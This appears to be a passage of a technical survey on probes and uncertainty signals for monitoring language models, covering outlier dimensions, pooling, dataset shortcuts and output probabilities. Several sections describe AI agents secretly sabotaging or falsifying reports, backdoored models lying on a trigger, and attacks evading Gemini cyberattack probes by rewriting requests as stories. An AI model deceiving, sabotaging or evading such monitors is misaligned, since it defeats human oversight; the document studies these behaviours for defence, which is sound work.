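In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that one to five of the 768 coordinates dominate cosine similarity in the later layers of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In layer 11 of XLNet, the average cosine similarity between random tokens is 0.98, and a single coordinate accounts for 99.6% of it.

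A coordinate with the same large value for every token would raise all similarities between tokens but could leave their ranking intact. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore compared the similarities before and after removing the top coordinate. The new similarities explained only 3% of the variance in the old ones in XLNet's last layer and 5% in BERT's layer 11, and the most similar pairs of tokens had mostly changed.

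Timkey and van Schijndel set coordinates to zero one at a time and found that those that dominated similarity did not have a dominant effect on the models' predictions. These coordinates correlated strongly with a token's position and with punctuation, so a detector that compares raw hidden states by cosine similarity may mostly be comparing token positions.

Massive activations cause a different problem for a probe that averages over a text. Suppose the first token has a value of 3,000 in one coordinate, and the other tokens are close to zero there. The first token adds 150 to the average over 20 tokens and 15 to the average over 200. The average in this coordinate therefore depends on the length of the text, and the probe can use it as a measure of length. Since wrong answers are often longer than right ones, the probe could detect some wrong answers by length alone.

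In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop or newline also has a massive activation. If it is about as large as the first token's, the coordinate's mean over a 20-token text is 300 with a full stop and 150 without one. The mean then depends on both length and punctuation.

Li and Subramani used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and counted how many components they needed to explain a given share of the variance in each layer. In BERT, Llama and Gemma, the number fell gradually with depth. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, very few components accounted for 90% or even 95% of the variance. This collapse coincided with outlier dimensions. The largest activation in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B was about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

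The first token may explain the difference. The tokenizers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia don't add a start marker by default, so the first word of a sentence occupies the position where the spike forms. Llama and Gemma put a marker there, which Li and Subramani left out because they measured only words. If one word in 20 has a value of 8,000 in some coordinate and the others are near zero, the variance of that coordinate is about 3 million. The other 1,535 coordinates in Qwen2.5-1.5B would each need a standard deviation of about 44 for their combined variance to match it.

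Probe accuracy stayed high in the collapsed layers. The grammatical information was still there, in directions that account for little of the variance.

### When scale matters to a linear probe

A linear probe can work well despite a large coordinate. If the coordinate is always 100, it adds the same amount to every score, and the offset $b$ can cancel it. If it varies between −100 and 100, a weight of 0.01 has the same effect as a weight of 1 on a coordinate that varies between −1 and 1. If a single set of weights fits the training data best and training finds it, rescaling the coordinates doesn't change the probe's predictions.

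Many probes don't meet these conditions. With 4,096 coordinates and a few hundred examples, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and the scale of the coordinates influences which one the training finds. Most probes also use regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Suppose two coordinates carry the same information, but one is 100 times larger. The probe's fit depends only on $100w_1+w_2$, while the usual penalty is

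$$\lambda(w_1^2+w_2^2).$$

For any given total, the L2 penalty is smallest when $w_1$ is 100 times $w_2$. The large coordinate's values are also 100 times larger, so it contributes 10,000 times as much to the score. This is harmless while the two coordinates agree, but if the large one varies with position on new data while the small one varies with the property of interest, the probe will follow position.

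A probe that uses the difference between the two class averages as its weights is even more vulnerable to outlier dimensions. Suppose an outlier dimension has a standard deviation of 100 and is unrelated to the label. With 100 examples per class, its two class averages will typically differ by about 14 by chance. The probe therefore gives it a weight of about 14, and it typically shifts an example's score by about 1,400 in either direction. A useful coordinate with a standard deviation of 1 and a class difference of 2 gets a weight of 2, which separates the average scores by only 4. The useful coordinate alone would give an AUROC of 0.92, but including the outlier lowers it to about 0.50.

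Dividing each weight by its coordinate's variance solves this problem. The outlier's weight falls from 14 to 0.0014, and its effect on the score from 1,400 to 0.14. Linear discriminant analysis does this and also corrects for correlations between coordinates.

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found that correcting for unequal and correlated coordinates matters in practice, though they did not single out outlier dimensions. They trained hallucination probes on three models of about 7 billion parameters, using matched pairs of examples. A version of linear discriminant analysis closed about 73% of the gap between a probe limited to one direction and a full classifier. Logistic regression with a penalty on its weights reached an AUROC of 0.952, and none of twelve more complex probes did better. More complex probes may have helped elsewhere partly because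 they handled such coordinates better.

Principal component analysis can remove the signal before the probe sees it. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 200 and the other 4,095 have a standard deviation of 1. The large coordinate accounts for

$$\frac{200^2}{200^2+4095}\approx 91\%$$

of the variance. A developer who keeps enough components to explain 90% will keep one, and discard almost everything else.

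### Standardising and choosing tokens

The usual repair is to standardise each coordinate, which means subtracting its average over the training data and dividing by its standard deviation:

$$z_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

After Timkey and van Schijndel did this, cosine similarity matched human judgements of word similarity more closely, and the later layers no longer seemed to represent words poorly.

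Standardising works less well on massive activations. Suppose a coordinate has a value of 3,000 at one token in 200 and varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1 at the others. Its overall standard deviation is about 212. After standardising, the large value becomes 14, and all the others are within about 0.01 of −0.07. This shrinks the spike but makes whatever the coordinate represented at the other tokens almost invisible. Losing one or two coordinates out of thousands in this way probably matters little.

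More importantly, standardising doesn't remove the information about length. The standardised values average 0.64 over a 20-token text and 0 over a 200-token text. If the developer averages first and standardises afterwards, the averages of 150 and 15 might become 1 and −1, which still separate short texts from long ones perfectly.

Leaving out the first token removes this signal and loses little information in models where that token's vector is nearly the same for every text. Where other tokens also have massive activations, a rule that skips any token with an unusually long vector would exclude them without a separate list of tokens for each model.

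Many probes read a single token just before the model's reply instead of averaging over tokens, so the first token's spike never enters the probe. If the chat template puts the same token there each time, any outlier values at that token are likely to be similar across texts. But reading a single position can be fragile for reasons unrelated to outliers. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that a typo sharply rotates the hidden state at the misspelled token and that the disturbance fades within a handful of tokens. A probe that reads a few tokens later mostly avoids it.

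Even with these precautions, a probe may learn the wrong direction. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, standardised every coordinate and averaged only over the model's response, which excludes the first token. They trained a probe on role-played deception with Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on three other kinds of deception. Its AUROC was 0.87 for denying insider trading when asked about it, 0.71 for concealing the trading in a report, and 0.61 for deliberately underperforming on a test.

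Yoo and Skapars reduced the activations to 100 principal components and used labelled examples from each test set to find the few that transferred best. With about 14 of these components, a probe still trained only on role-play reached 0.93 on the trading reports and 0.83 on underperformance. The same number of highest-variance components did much worse on both. Having a language model read examples for each component and pick the most general-looking ones also raised the scores, to 0.88 and 0.66, without any test labels. The activations contained the information the original probe needed, but the probe relied on features specific to role-play, so oversized coordinates are an unlikely cause of its failure.

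### Learned pooling and the Gemini probes

Instead of averaging, a probe can learn how much weight to give each token. An attention probe with one head computes

$$s=\sum_j p_j\,(v\cdot x_j),\qquad p_j=\frac{\exp(q\cdot x_j)}{\sum_i\exp(q\cdot x_i)},$$

where $x_j$ is the hidden state of token $j$, and $q$ and $v$ are vectors that the probe learns from labelled examples.

The probe's attention looks like the model's but has a different purpose. A head in the model is trained to help predict the next token. Its query changes from token to token, and later layers process what it copies. The probe is trained only to predict the labels. It uses the same $q$ for every text and turns the weighted values directly into a score. Its weights therefore show which tokens the probe used to classify the text, not which tokens the model used.

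An attention probe can still develop an attention sink. If the first token has a value of 3,000 in a coordinate where $q$ has a weight of 0.01, that coordinate raises the token's score by 30. This multiplies the token's share before normalisation by about $10^{13}$, so it receives practically all the attention in any text. If the weight is −0.01 instead, the first token receives practically none. Standardising the inputs makes both extremes less likely.

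Learned pooling often helps. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* cites a 2025 comparison by McKenzie and colleagues in which attention, softmax and mean pooling worked best for detecting high-stakes conversations. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) found that attention probes beat linear ones at predicting hallucinations before the model answers. In its tests, question length alone predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.60, so length is unlikely to explain most of the probes' success.

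The Gemini probes for cyberattack requests show where learned pooling can fail. Kramár and colleagues trained most of them only on short prompts, but the long harmless prompts in the tests averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
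| Attention within ten-token windows, highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% |

At one point the paper says the attention probe raises too many false alarms on long prompts, but these results show the opposite problem, missed detections. Dilution explains them well. A suspicious token that scores 7 higher than every other token gets 52% of the attention weight in a text of 1,000 tokens but only 0.12% in one of 900,000. Using the score of the highest-scoring window avoids this, because harmless text elsewhere can't reduce it. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

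A massive activation at the first token could add to the problem. A value of 3,000 adds 30 to the average over 100 tokens but almost nothing to the average over 900,000, so a probe that had learned to use it would shift its scores for all long prompts in the same direction. Kramár and colleagues attribute the failure to dilution, but the comparison of pooling methods doesn't separate dilution from this effect.

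Even with better pooling, the probes remained vulnerable to determined attackers. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the attacks as stories, the windowed probe missed 42% of them, and a monitor using Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Letting the probe decide the clear cases and sending about 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower overall error than either alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide.

### Probes for deception and sabotage

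In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that probes can compete with monitors that use much more compute. They built a set of 163,016 conversations, half of which contain a statement that the model has reason to believe is false. They controlled for length and number of messages so that a probe could not succeed by detecting those differences.

They tested the probes on agents with secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. After each action, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and filled in the answer once as "Yes" and once as "No". The score is the difference between the probe's outputs for the two answers. For a linear probe, this cancels anything identical in both versions, such as a constant outlier dimension or the length of the conversation so far. The cancellation isn't exact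 for their most flexible probe, a small transformer.

The strongest probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two sets of agent tasks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read only the agent's actions. The agents had instructions to sabotage, so the tests don't show how well the probes detect unprompted sabotage. On the second set, Hollinsworth and colleagues had to ask specifically about a "hidden side task", because vaguer questions caused false alarms in long episodes.

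A further test used two models trained to have different hidden goals. Both models denied having one particular goal, which was a lie for one and true for the other. The probe distinguished the two models with an AUROC of 0.995. A monitor that reads only the text could not do this, because the conversations had the same structure and denial.

In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of positive cases when false alarms were limited to 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when they were limited to 1%. The researchers probed the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts of Gemini agents, so the result shows that GLM's activations distinguish the falsified reports, but not whether Gemini represented them as false.

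Other lie detectors appear to respond to whether the model obeys its instructions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a test in which every true answer came from an ordinary assistant and every false answer from a persona instructed to contradict the facts. The system prompt alone predicted the label perfectly, and most earlier probes did reasonably well. Some of these probes failed when the same persona prompt preceded both true and false answers, apparently because the true answers disobeyed the instructions.

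Developers already use internal monitors despite such failures. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports that Anthropic runs injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Anthropic is also building production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but that the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That judgement is about tools more elaborate than a linear probe, and the update gives no error rate for either.

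### Shortcuts through position, length and dataset

Timkey and van Schijndel traced the distortion of cosine similarity to outlier dimensions by removing those dimensions and measuring the change. Studies of safety probes have mostly found a different problem, in which the training examples let a probe succeed without detecting the intended property.

Kale and Vishwanath show most clearly that position and length can predict the labels used to test an injection probe. The usual test compares moments just after an agent has read an injection (positives) with other moments in the same attacked runs (negatives). Injections arrive at predictable points and lengthen the tool's output, so a classifier that used only seven numbers about position and length, and nothing from the model, had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. With only the four position numbers, the AUROC was 0.80 to 0.86.

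They then compared each attack with the same point in a clean run, and with a harmless notice formatted the same way. The table gives medians over six open models, in applications used to train the probes. The last column uses a stricter threshold, set to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in those applications.

| Probe | Clean moments flagged | Harmless notices flagged | Successful attacks caught |
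|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80% | 98% | 79% |
| Logistic regression, same training data | 59% | 95% | 91% |
| Logistic regression, with matched harmless examples | 17% | 11% | 95% |

The standard probe had standardised inputs and read only one token, just before the agent's reply, so its false alarms can't be explained by an oversized dimension or by an average that includes the first token. Outlier dimensions could still help encode position, since Timkey and van Schijndel found that the outlier dimensions they studied correlated with it. Retraining the probes without these dimensions would test this, but position can probably be read from many other dimensions too.

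Changing the training data removed most of the false alarms, but the harmless examples had to come from the same positions as the attacks. In a separate comparison, adding clean examples from those positions reduced false alarms on clean runs from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number from other positions reduced them only to 45%.

The improvement was less consistent in new applications. With a threshold set on the training applications, the improved probe caught 82% of successful attacks and the standard probe caught 80%. With a threshold set on the new application's own traffic, the improved probe caught 74% and the standard probe caught 87%. A threshold high enough to flag only 1% of normal traffic already excludes most of the clean moments that the standard probe scores too highly.

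Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, found a visual version of the problem. They added banners containing malicious instructions to website screenshots and trained a probe on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The probe separated these screenshots from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. When they replaced the instructions with gibberish of the same length, the AUROC against clean screenshots was also 0.998. Between malicious and gibberish banners, the AUROC was 0.489.

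The probe was somewhat sensitive to content, ranking malicious banners above harmless instructions with an AUROC of 0.718, but it had mainly learned to detect a banner with text on it. These comparisons involve only 20 test runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. Li and colleagues had standardised the features here too.

Their test of injections in text should be interpreted more cautiously. Four numbers about each step were enough for a perfect AUROC, while the probe reached 0.71 and 0.77 on two kinds of injection. One of the four was the difference in length between the step and its clean version, which is zero for every clean example and positive for every attack. A real monitor would not have that number. The result shows that length revealed the label in this dataset, but not that the probe used length.

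A probe can also recognise which dataset an example comes from. If all the emails from one source are harmless, a probe can classify them correctly by recognising their format. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets of harmful and harmless prompts, many of which contain only one kind. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when training and test examples came from the same datasets. The AUROC fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 points.

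Some of this gap may come from how Fomin calculated it. A different classifier scores each held-out dataset, and combining the scores into one AUROC penalises any difference in the classifiers' offsets. Accuracy at a fixed threshold also fell, by 1 to 25 points depending on the dataset, so an operator who deployed such a probe would still notice the difference.

Another classifier could identify the dataset from the same activations with 89% accuracy, so a probe could use the dataset as a shortcut. Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Disabling 14 suspicious features changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, and removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset made performance on held-out datasets slightly worse. The directions that identify datasets overlap with those that identify harmful prompts, so removing them also removes useful information. None of Fomin's seven corrections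 rescales outlier dimensions, so the role of those dimensions is still unknown.

Control probes can measure how much of a score depends on a known shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning will lead to a correct answer when inserted into another run. States from earlier in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The control probes were trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position, so they could learn only each position's success rate. The real probes outscored them in all 50 cases at the main layers, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

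Some probes fail such a test. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) trained a probe to locate the step at which a 4-billion-parameter model's reasoning goes wrong. In all ten runs, the probe matched or did worse than a rule that uses only the length of the reasoning and always picks a late step.

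## What output probabilities show, and how they compare with internal signals

A monitor that uses output probabilities doesn't have to choose among heads, layers and coordinates, as it would with attention scores and probes, because the model has already combined them into one distribution over the next token. But that distribution only describes which token is likely to come next, and uncertainty about the facts is just one of several things that can spread it out.

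### Token probability, entropy and semantic entropy

The simplest score uses the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote. For an answer of $N$ tokens with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$, a monitor can take the probability of the whole answer or its perplexity:

$$P=\prod_{i=1}^{N}p_i,\qquad \text{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\Big)$$

If every token has a probability of 0.9, a two-token answer has a probability of 0.81 and a 20-token answer has a probability of 0.12. Both have a perplexity of 1.11, because perplexity is computed from the same token probabilities but normalized for length.

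Entropy, here $-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$ over all possible next tokens $v$, takes the alternatives into account as well.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and a model assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "Canberra", 0.3 to "The" and 0.2 to "It" as the first token. The entropy is 1.03. A second model assigns 0.5 each to "Canberra" and "Sydney", for an entropy of 0.69. The first model has the higher entropy even if all three of its openings lead to Canberra ("The capital is Canberra", "It's Canberra") and only the phrasing is uncertain.

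Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, avoids this problem. The monitor samples several answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy over the groups. If ten samples from the first model all mean Canberra, there is one group and the semantic entropy is 0. If six mean Canberra and four mean Sydney, it is 0.67.

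The extra samples make this method slow. In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1 8B took an average of 1.16 seconds per answer without the method and 6.40 seconds with it.

### From massive activations to the logits

Massive activations mostly don't overwhelm the logits, even though they dominate the residual stream wherever they occur. This is partly because the model predicts each token from the final vector of the token before it. The first token's final vector is therefore used only to predict the second token of the prompt, which no monitor scores.

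The spikes are also usually gone by the time the model computes its logits. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that late blocks cancel them. In Llama 3 8B, the last feed-forward block does this, while in Qwen2.5 14B, four of the last seven blocks do. The cancellation matters most where a full stop has a massive activation, because the model uses the full stop's vector to predict how the next sentence begins.

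The final normalisation limits the effect of any remaining spike. It gives every vector the same length, so a spike can't make the whole vector larger, but it can shrink the other coordinates. If the rest of the vector has length 100 and a spike of 50 remains, the total length is about 112, and normalisation makes the other coordinates about 11% smaller than they would be without the spike.

Massive activations can still affect the logits of later tokens through attention. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024), Nicola Cancedda sorted the directions of the residual stream by how strongly they affect the logits through the output matrix $W_{\text{head}}$, then divided them into 20 bands (about 205 directions each for a model with 4,096 coordinates). A signal in the weakest band is "dark", meaning it hardly changes the logits directly.

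Cancedda then removed bands of the spectrum from the model's intermediate vectors and measured how well it still predicted text. He found that dark signals are responsible for attention sinks, and that the tokens that draw the most attention have large components in the dark directions. Removing sizable parts of the spectrum did little damage as long as the sinks remained. A signal that has little direct effect through the output matrix can therefore matter a great deal, because it determines how much heads switch off and so what they add to other tokens.

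Models can also use dark directions to change the logits through the final normalisation. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes "entropy neurons", hidden units in the last layers that write mostly to directions the output matrix maps to nearly zero. Their output lengthens the vector without favouring any token. Normalisation then scales the vector back, which brings all the logits closer together.

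Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, so their probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. An entropy neuron adds a perpendicular component as long as the rest of the vector. This makes the vector $\sqrt2$ times longer, so normalisation divides every logit by $\sqrt2$, and the probabilities become 0.77, 0.19 and 0.05. The entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.66, but the order of the tokens stays the same. The paper reports such neurons in GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B.

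The same paper describes "token frequency neurons" in Pythia 410M, which move the output probabilities towards or away from each token's overall frequency in text. The model's entropy tends to be higher when its output is closer to these frequencies. An entropy-based monitor therefore partly measures how close the output is to overall token frequencies and partly measures an adjustment the model learned in training, both of which may or may not track real doubt.

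### Confident errors

Low uncertainty doesn't rule out an error. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia and all ten sampled answers are "Sydney", the semantic entropy is 0, just as it would be if all ten were "Canberra".

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested their detector, RAUQ, which combines token probabilities with attention, on Llama-3.1 8B's answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Of the 20 answers with the highest uncertainty scores, 95% were wrong. Of the 20 with the lowest, 50% were also wrong, mostly because the model repeated a popular belief, so a low score on these questions was not good evidence that an answer was correct.

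### Deliberate falsehoods

A model can also assign high probabilities to a sentence it would call false if asked. If it is instructed to lie about Australia's capital, "Sydney" is a likely next token, and a probability near 1 would correctly predict what the model is about to write.

In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) compared token probabilities with models' reports about their own answers. They ran Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash on three benchmarks with 734 scenarios in total. They used five system prompts, ranging from a neutral one to one that told the model to give a false answer with maximum certainty. After each answer, the model rated how likely the answer was to be true (its belief) and how firmly it could defend the answer (its commitment), choosing from ten categories for each.

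GPT-5-Nano read the question, the reasoning and the answer, and flagged deceptive responses. Its labels agreed well with those of human annotators on deceptive responses (an F1 score of 0.92), but they matched Gemini 3.8 Flash's labels on only 69.5% of a separate sample of 600.

When the models gave deceptive answers as instructed, their average belief was between 0.05 and 0.12, but their commitment was much higher. Demanding maximum certainty raised Qwen's commitment on one benchmark from 0.44 to 0.85 but left its belief at 0.05. Annotators who compared two deceptive answers to the same prompt chose the one with higher commitment as more likely to influence them in 37 of 47 cases.

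The two prompts that did not ask for falsehoods test a monitor better, because a detector can't succeed on them by recognising the instruction to lie. The table gives AUROCs for identifying the responses that the judge flagged.

| Model and benchmark | Low reported belief | Low token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, DeceptionBench | 0.884 | 0.603 |
| Qwen3-32B, MASK | 0.864 | 0.608 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, DeceptionBench | 0.716 | 0.522 |
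| GLM-4.7-Flash, MASK | 0.825 | 0.737 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, DeceptionBench | 0.600 | 0.754 |

Reported belief is clearly better than token probability for Qwen and GLM. Token probability is better for GPT-OSS, but that result rests on only 33 deceptive responses, 27 of them with a usable belief report. The comparison also puts token probability at some disadvantage, because Asad and colleagues averaged it over the whole response, including the reasoning and the reports. Qwen's responses to DeceptionBench were about 540 tokens long, so a short false answer could hardly change the average.

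Entropy didn't move in a consistent direction either. On one benchmark, instructing the models to state a plain falsehood raised average entropy by 0.16 in GPT-OSS and 0.04 in GLM, but lowered it by 0.14 in Qwen. A threshold set on one of these models could therefore fail on another.

Training can also stop reported belief from signalling false answers. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the prompt contained a trigger. When the trigger was a woman's name, Qwen2.5-72B gave 188 false answers to 200 questions, with an average reported belief of 0.87. The AUROC for separating these false answers from correct answers to prompts without the trigger was 0.53 using reported belief and 0.45 using token probability. In the five other trained models that met the inclusion criteria, the AUROC for token probability ranged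 from 0.70 to 0.98. Those figures may be too high because every false answer followed a trigger and no correct answer did, so the AUROC could partly reflect the difference in prompts.

The same study also tested the residual stream, and the result bears on the averaging problem from the previous section. Asad and colleagues trained probes on Qwen and GPT-OSS while the models judged whether a given response was deceptive, and reached AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96. They then applied the probes to activations averaged over the models' own responses as they wrote them. Probes trained without the reasoning had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.69 on these activations.

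This result may not reflect a real signal, because 5% of random directions scored above 0.73 on Qwen and above 0.82 on GPT-OSS. Asad and colleagues explain that a few components dominate the averaged activations, and that the first tracks response length. Almost any direction picks up some of that component, so it can separate deceptive responses from honest ones if their lengths differ. They did not test whether massive activations cause this dominance, but a spike at a single token would have a similar effect on an average.

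### Attention, hidden states and probabilities on the same tasks

RAUQ compares the three families on hallucination most broadly. It builds on the observation that a few heads attend less to the previous token when the model writes something false. When asked what Henry VIII is holding in a portrait, Llama-3.1 8B wrote "falcon" instead of gloves and a dagger. One head in layer 29 attended strongly to the previous token throughout the answer, except at "falcon".

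In each layer, RAUQ selects the head with the highest average attention to the previous token. This tends to exclude heads with a strong sink, because a head that gives 90% of its attention to the first token has at most 10% left for the previous one. RAUQ then computes a confidence for every token $i$ after the first:

$$c_i=\alpha\,p_i+(1-\alpha)\,a_i\,c_{i-1},\qquad c_1=p_1$$

Here $p_i$ is the token's probability, $a_i$ is the selected head's attention to the previous token, and $\alpha$ is 0.2 for base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. If $p_i$ and $c_{i-1}$ are both 0.9, an attention weight of 0.5 gives a confidence $c_i$ of 0.54, and a weight of 0.1 gives 0.25. A layer's uncertainty is the average of $-\log c_i$, and the final score is the highest uncertainty among the middle layers.

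RAUQ needs no labelled examples and adds less than 1% to the running time. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested it on 12 datasets, mainly with four base models of 7 to 10 billion parameters. They took the labels from automatic quality measures, such as exact accuracy for math problems and similarity to a reference answer for most other questions. The table shows their AUROCs, averaged over the four models.

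| Method | What it uses | Questions | Summaries | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAUQ | Attention and probabilities | 0.727 | 0.703 | 0.718 |
| Perplexity | Probabilities | 0.714 | 0.711 | 0.704 |
| Probability of the whole answer | Probabilities | 0.720 | 0.649 | 0.686 |
| Semantic entropy | Several sampled answers | 0.683 | 0.575 | 0.663 |
| Eigenscore | Hidden states of several answers | 0.660 | 0.550 | 0.630 |
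| Attention Score | Attention | 0.518 | 0.552 | 0.544 |

Over all tasks, RAUQ averages 0.716 and perplexity 0.710. On summaries, perplexity beats RAUQ on two of the four models and on average, although the paper describes RAUQ as substantially better than every other method there. The Attention Score, the log-determinant of the attention map, is little better than guessing. Semantic entropy takes five times as much computation as perplexity and does worse here, but it was designed for a narrower kind of error than a low-quality summary or translation.

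The gain is larger on the prediction rejection ratio, the measure Vazhentsev and colleagues prefer. It measures how much average answer quality rises when a user discards the most uncertain answers, up to half of them. Random discarding scores 0 and perfect discarding scores 1. With Llama-3.1 8B, RAUQ scores 0.413 and perplexity scores 0.370. Other tables in the paper give 0.395 and 0.388 for RAUQ with apparently the same settings, so part of its lead over perplexity may be noise.

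Most of this performance comes from the probabilities. The Attention Score alone reaches 0.069, and restricting it to the answer and the selected heads raises it only to 0.144. On models trained to follow instructions, RAUQ uses entropy instead of token probability and sets $\alpha$ to 0.9, so the attention term has a weight of only 0.1. RAUQ averages 0.379 on these models, compared with 0.365 for mean token entropy. The exception is summarization, where the Attention Score did best on both of these models.

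#### Detectors that need training

Trained detectors do better on the kind of data they were trained on. Vazhentsev and colleagues trained several detectors for Llama-3.1 8B, once using the dataset they would be tested on and once using all the other datasets. The table gives average rejection ratios over ten datasets. The figures for the two probability scores come from averaging the paper's results on the same ten.

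| Detector | What it uses | Trained on the test dataset | Trained on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheeps | Hidden states | 0.511 | 0.221 |
| Lookback ratio | Attention | 0.495 | 0.166 |
| SATRMD+MSP | Hidden states and answer probability | 0.487 | 0.279 |
| RAUQ | Attention and probabilities | 0.432 (no training) | 0.432 (no training) |
| Perplexity | Probabilities | 0.385 (no training) | 0.385 (no training) |
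| Probability of the whole answer | Probabilities | 0.368 (no training) | 0.368 (no training) |

On the kind of data the detectors were trained on, the best hidden-state detector and the lookback ratio perform similarly, and both do much better than perplexity. On new data, perplexity beats all three trained detectors. However, the ten datasets range from news summaries to school math, so the new data was quite different from the training data, and a detector trained on one kind of question might transfer better to a similar kind. The comparison also covers only one model.

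Van Dijk's attention-divergence probe is one of the trained detectors, and it needs only one pass through the model. He tested it on three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters and labelled most answers by matching them against reference strings. He trained and tested each classifier on the same dataset, and left transfer between datasets to future work.

With Mistral-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.78. He compares this with 0.71 for topological divergence, 0.70 for semantic entropy and 0.55 for perplexity, all taken from Bazarova and colleagues' paper, which may have used different prompts and labels. Semantic entropy and perplexity also weren't trained on HotpotQA, so the comparison doesn't show that attention contains more information than output probabilities.

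His comparison with hidden states is fairer in this respect, because both probes were trained. With Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA, the hidden-state probe scored 0.850 and the attention probe 0.835. On TruthfulQA, the attention probe scored 0.906 and the hidden-state probe 0.823, but these results also come from two different papers. Van Dijk used a multiple-choice version in which the model answers with one letter, and tested only 216 questions across three random samples.

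Hidden states may have a clearer advantage over output probabilities when the label concerns a text's content rather than an answer's accuracy. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, trained classifiers on the hidden states of three models to recognise unsafe content and sentiment. The classifiers outperformed methods that reuse only the model's logits, and they didn't need a second model. This result is less surprising than a similar one on hallucination would be, because a next-token distribution need not show whether a text is unsafe.

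### Does combining signals add information?

RAUQ's gain over perplexity may come partly from answer length. The first token's confidence is its probability, while every later token's confidence also depends on an attention weight below 1. Suppose every token has a probability of 0.9 and every attention weight is 0.5. The confidences then fall from 0.90 to 0.54 to 0.40, approaching 0.30. The uncertainty score is 0.36 for a two-token answer and 1.10 for a 20-token answer, while perplexity is 1.11 for both.

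The results on SciQ, a set of science questions with answers of at most 20 tokens, fit this explanation. Averaged over the four models, the rejection ratio is 0.26 for perplexity, 0.49 for the probability of the whole answer and 0.49 for RAUQ. Perplexity differs from whole-answer probability only in adjusting for length, so length must be informative on this dataset. SciQ accounts for about 72% of RAUQ's average advantage over perplexity across the 12 datasets.

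Attention probably contributes something too. Using Llama-3.1 8B, Vazhentsev and colleagues tested a version of RAUQ in which a token's confidence doesn't depend on the previous token's, so length should matter less. It still scored 0.485 on SciQ, compared with 0.506 for the full method. Testing RAUQ on answers of equal length would show how much of the gain remains.

Adding a signal can also make a detector worse. SATRMD+MSP, which combines hidden states with the probability of the whole answer, scored 0.279 on new datasets. The probability alone, which needs no training, scored 0.368. The combined detector apparently did worse because it had learned patterns in the hidden states that did not hold on the new datasets.

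LEMON, the detector for unseen models, provides better evidence that output probabilities and internal signals can complement each other. It uses attention as well as probabilities, and it outperformed a detector that was also trained but used only probabilities.

Attention and output probabilities may still both reflect the difficulty of the question. Van Dijk predicted wrong answers to TriviaQA with an AUROC of 0.77 using attention features from the prompt alone, compared with 0.87 using features from the answer alone. Much of the signal therefore reflects which questions the model tends to get wrong, and the model is likely to assign lower probabilities to its words on those questions too.

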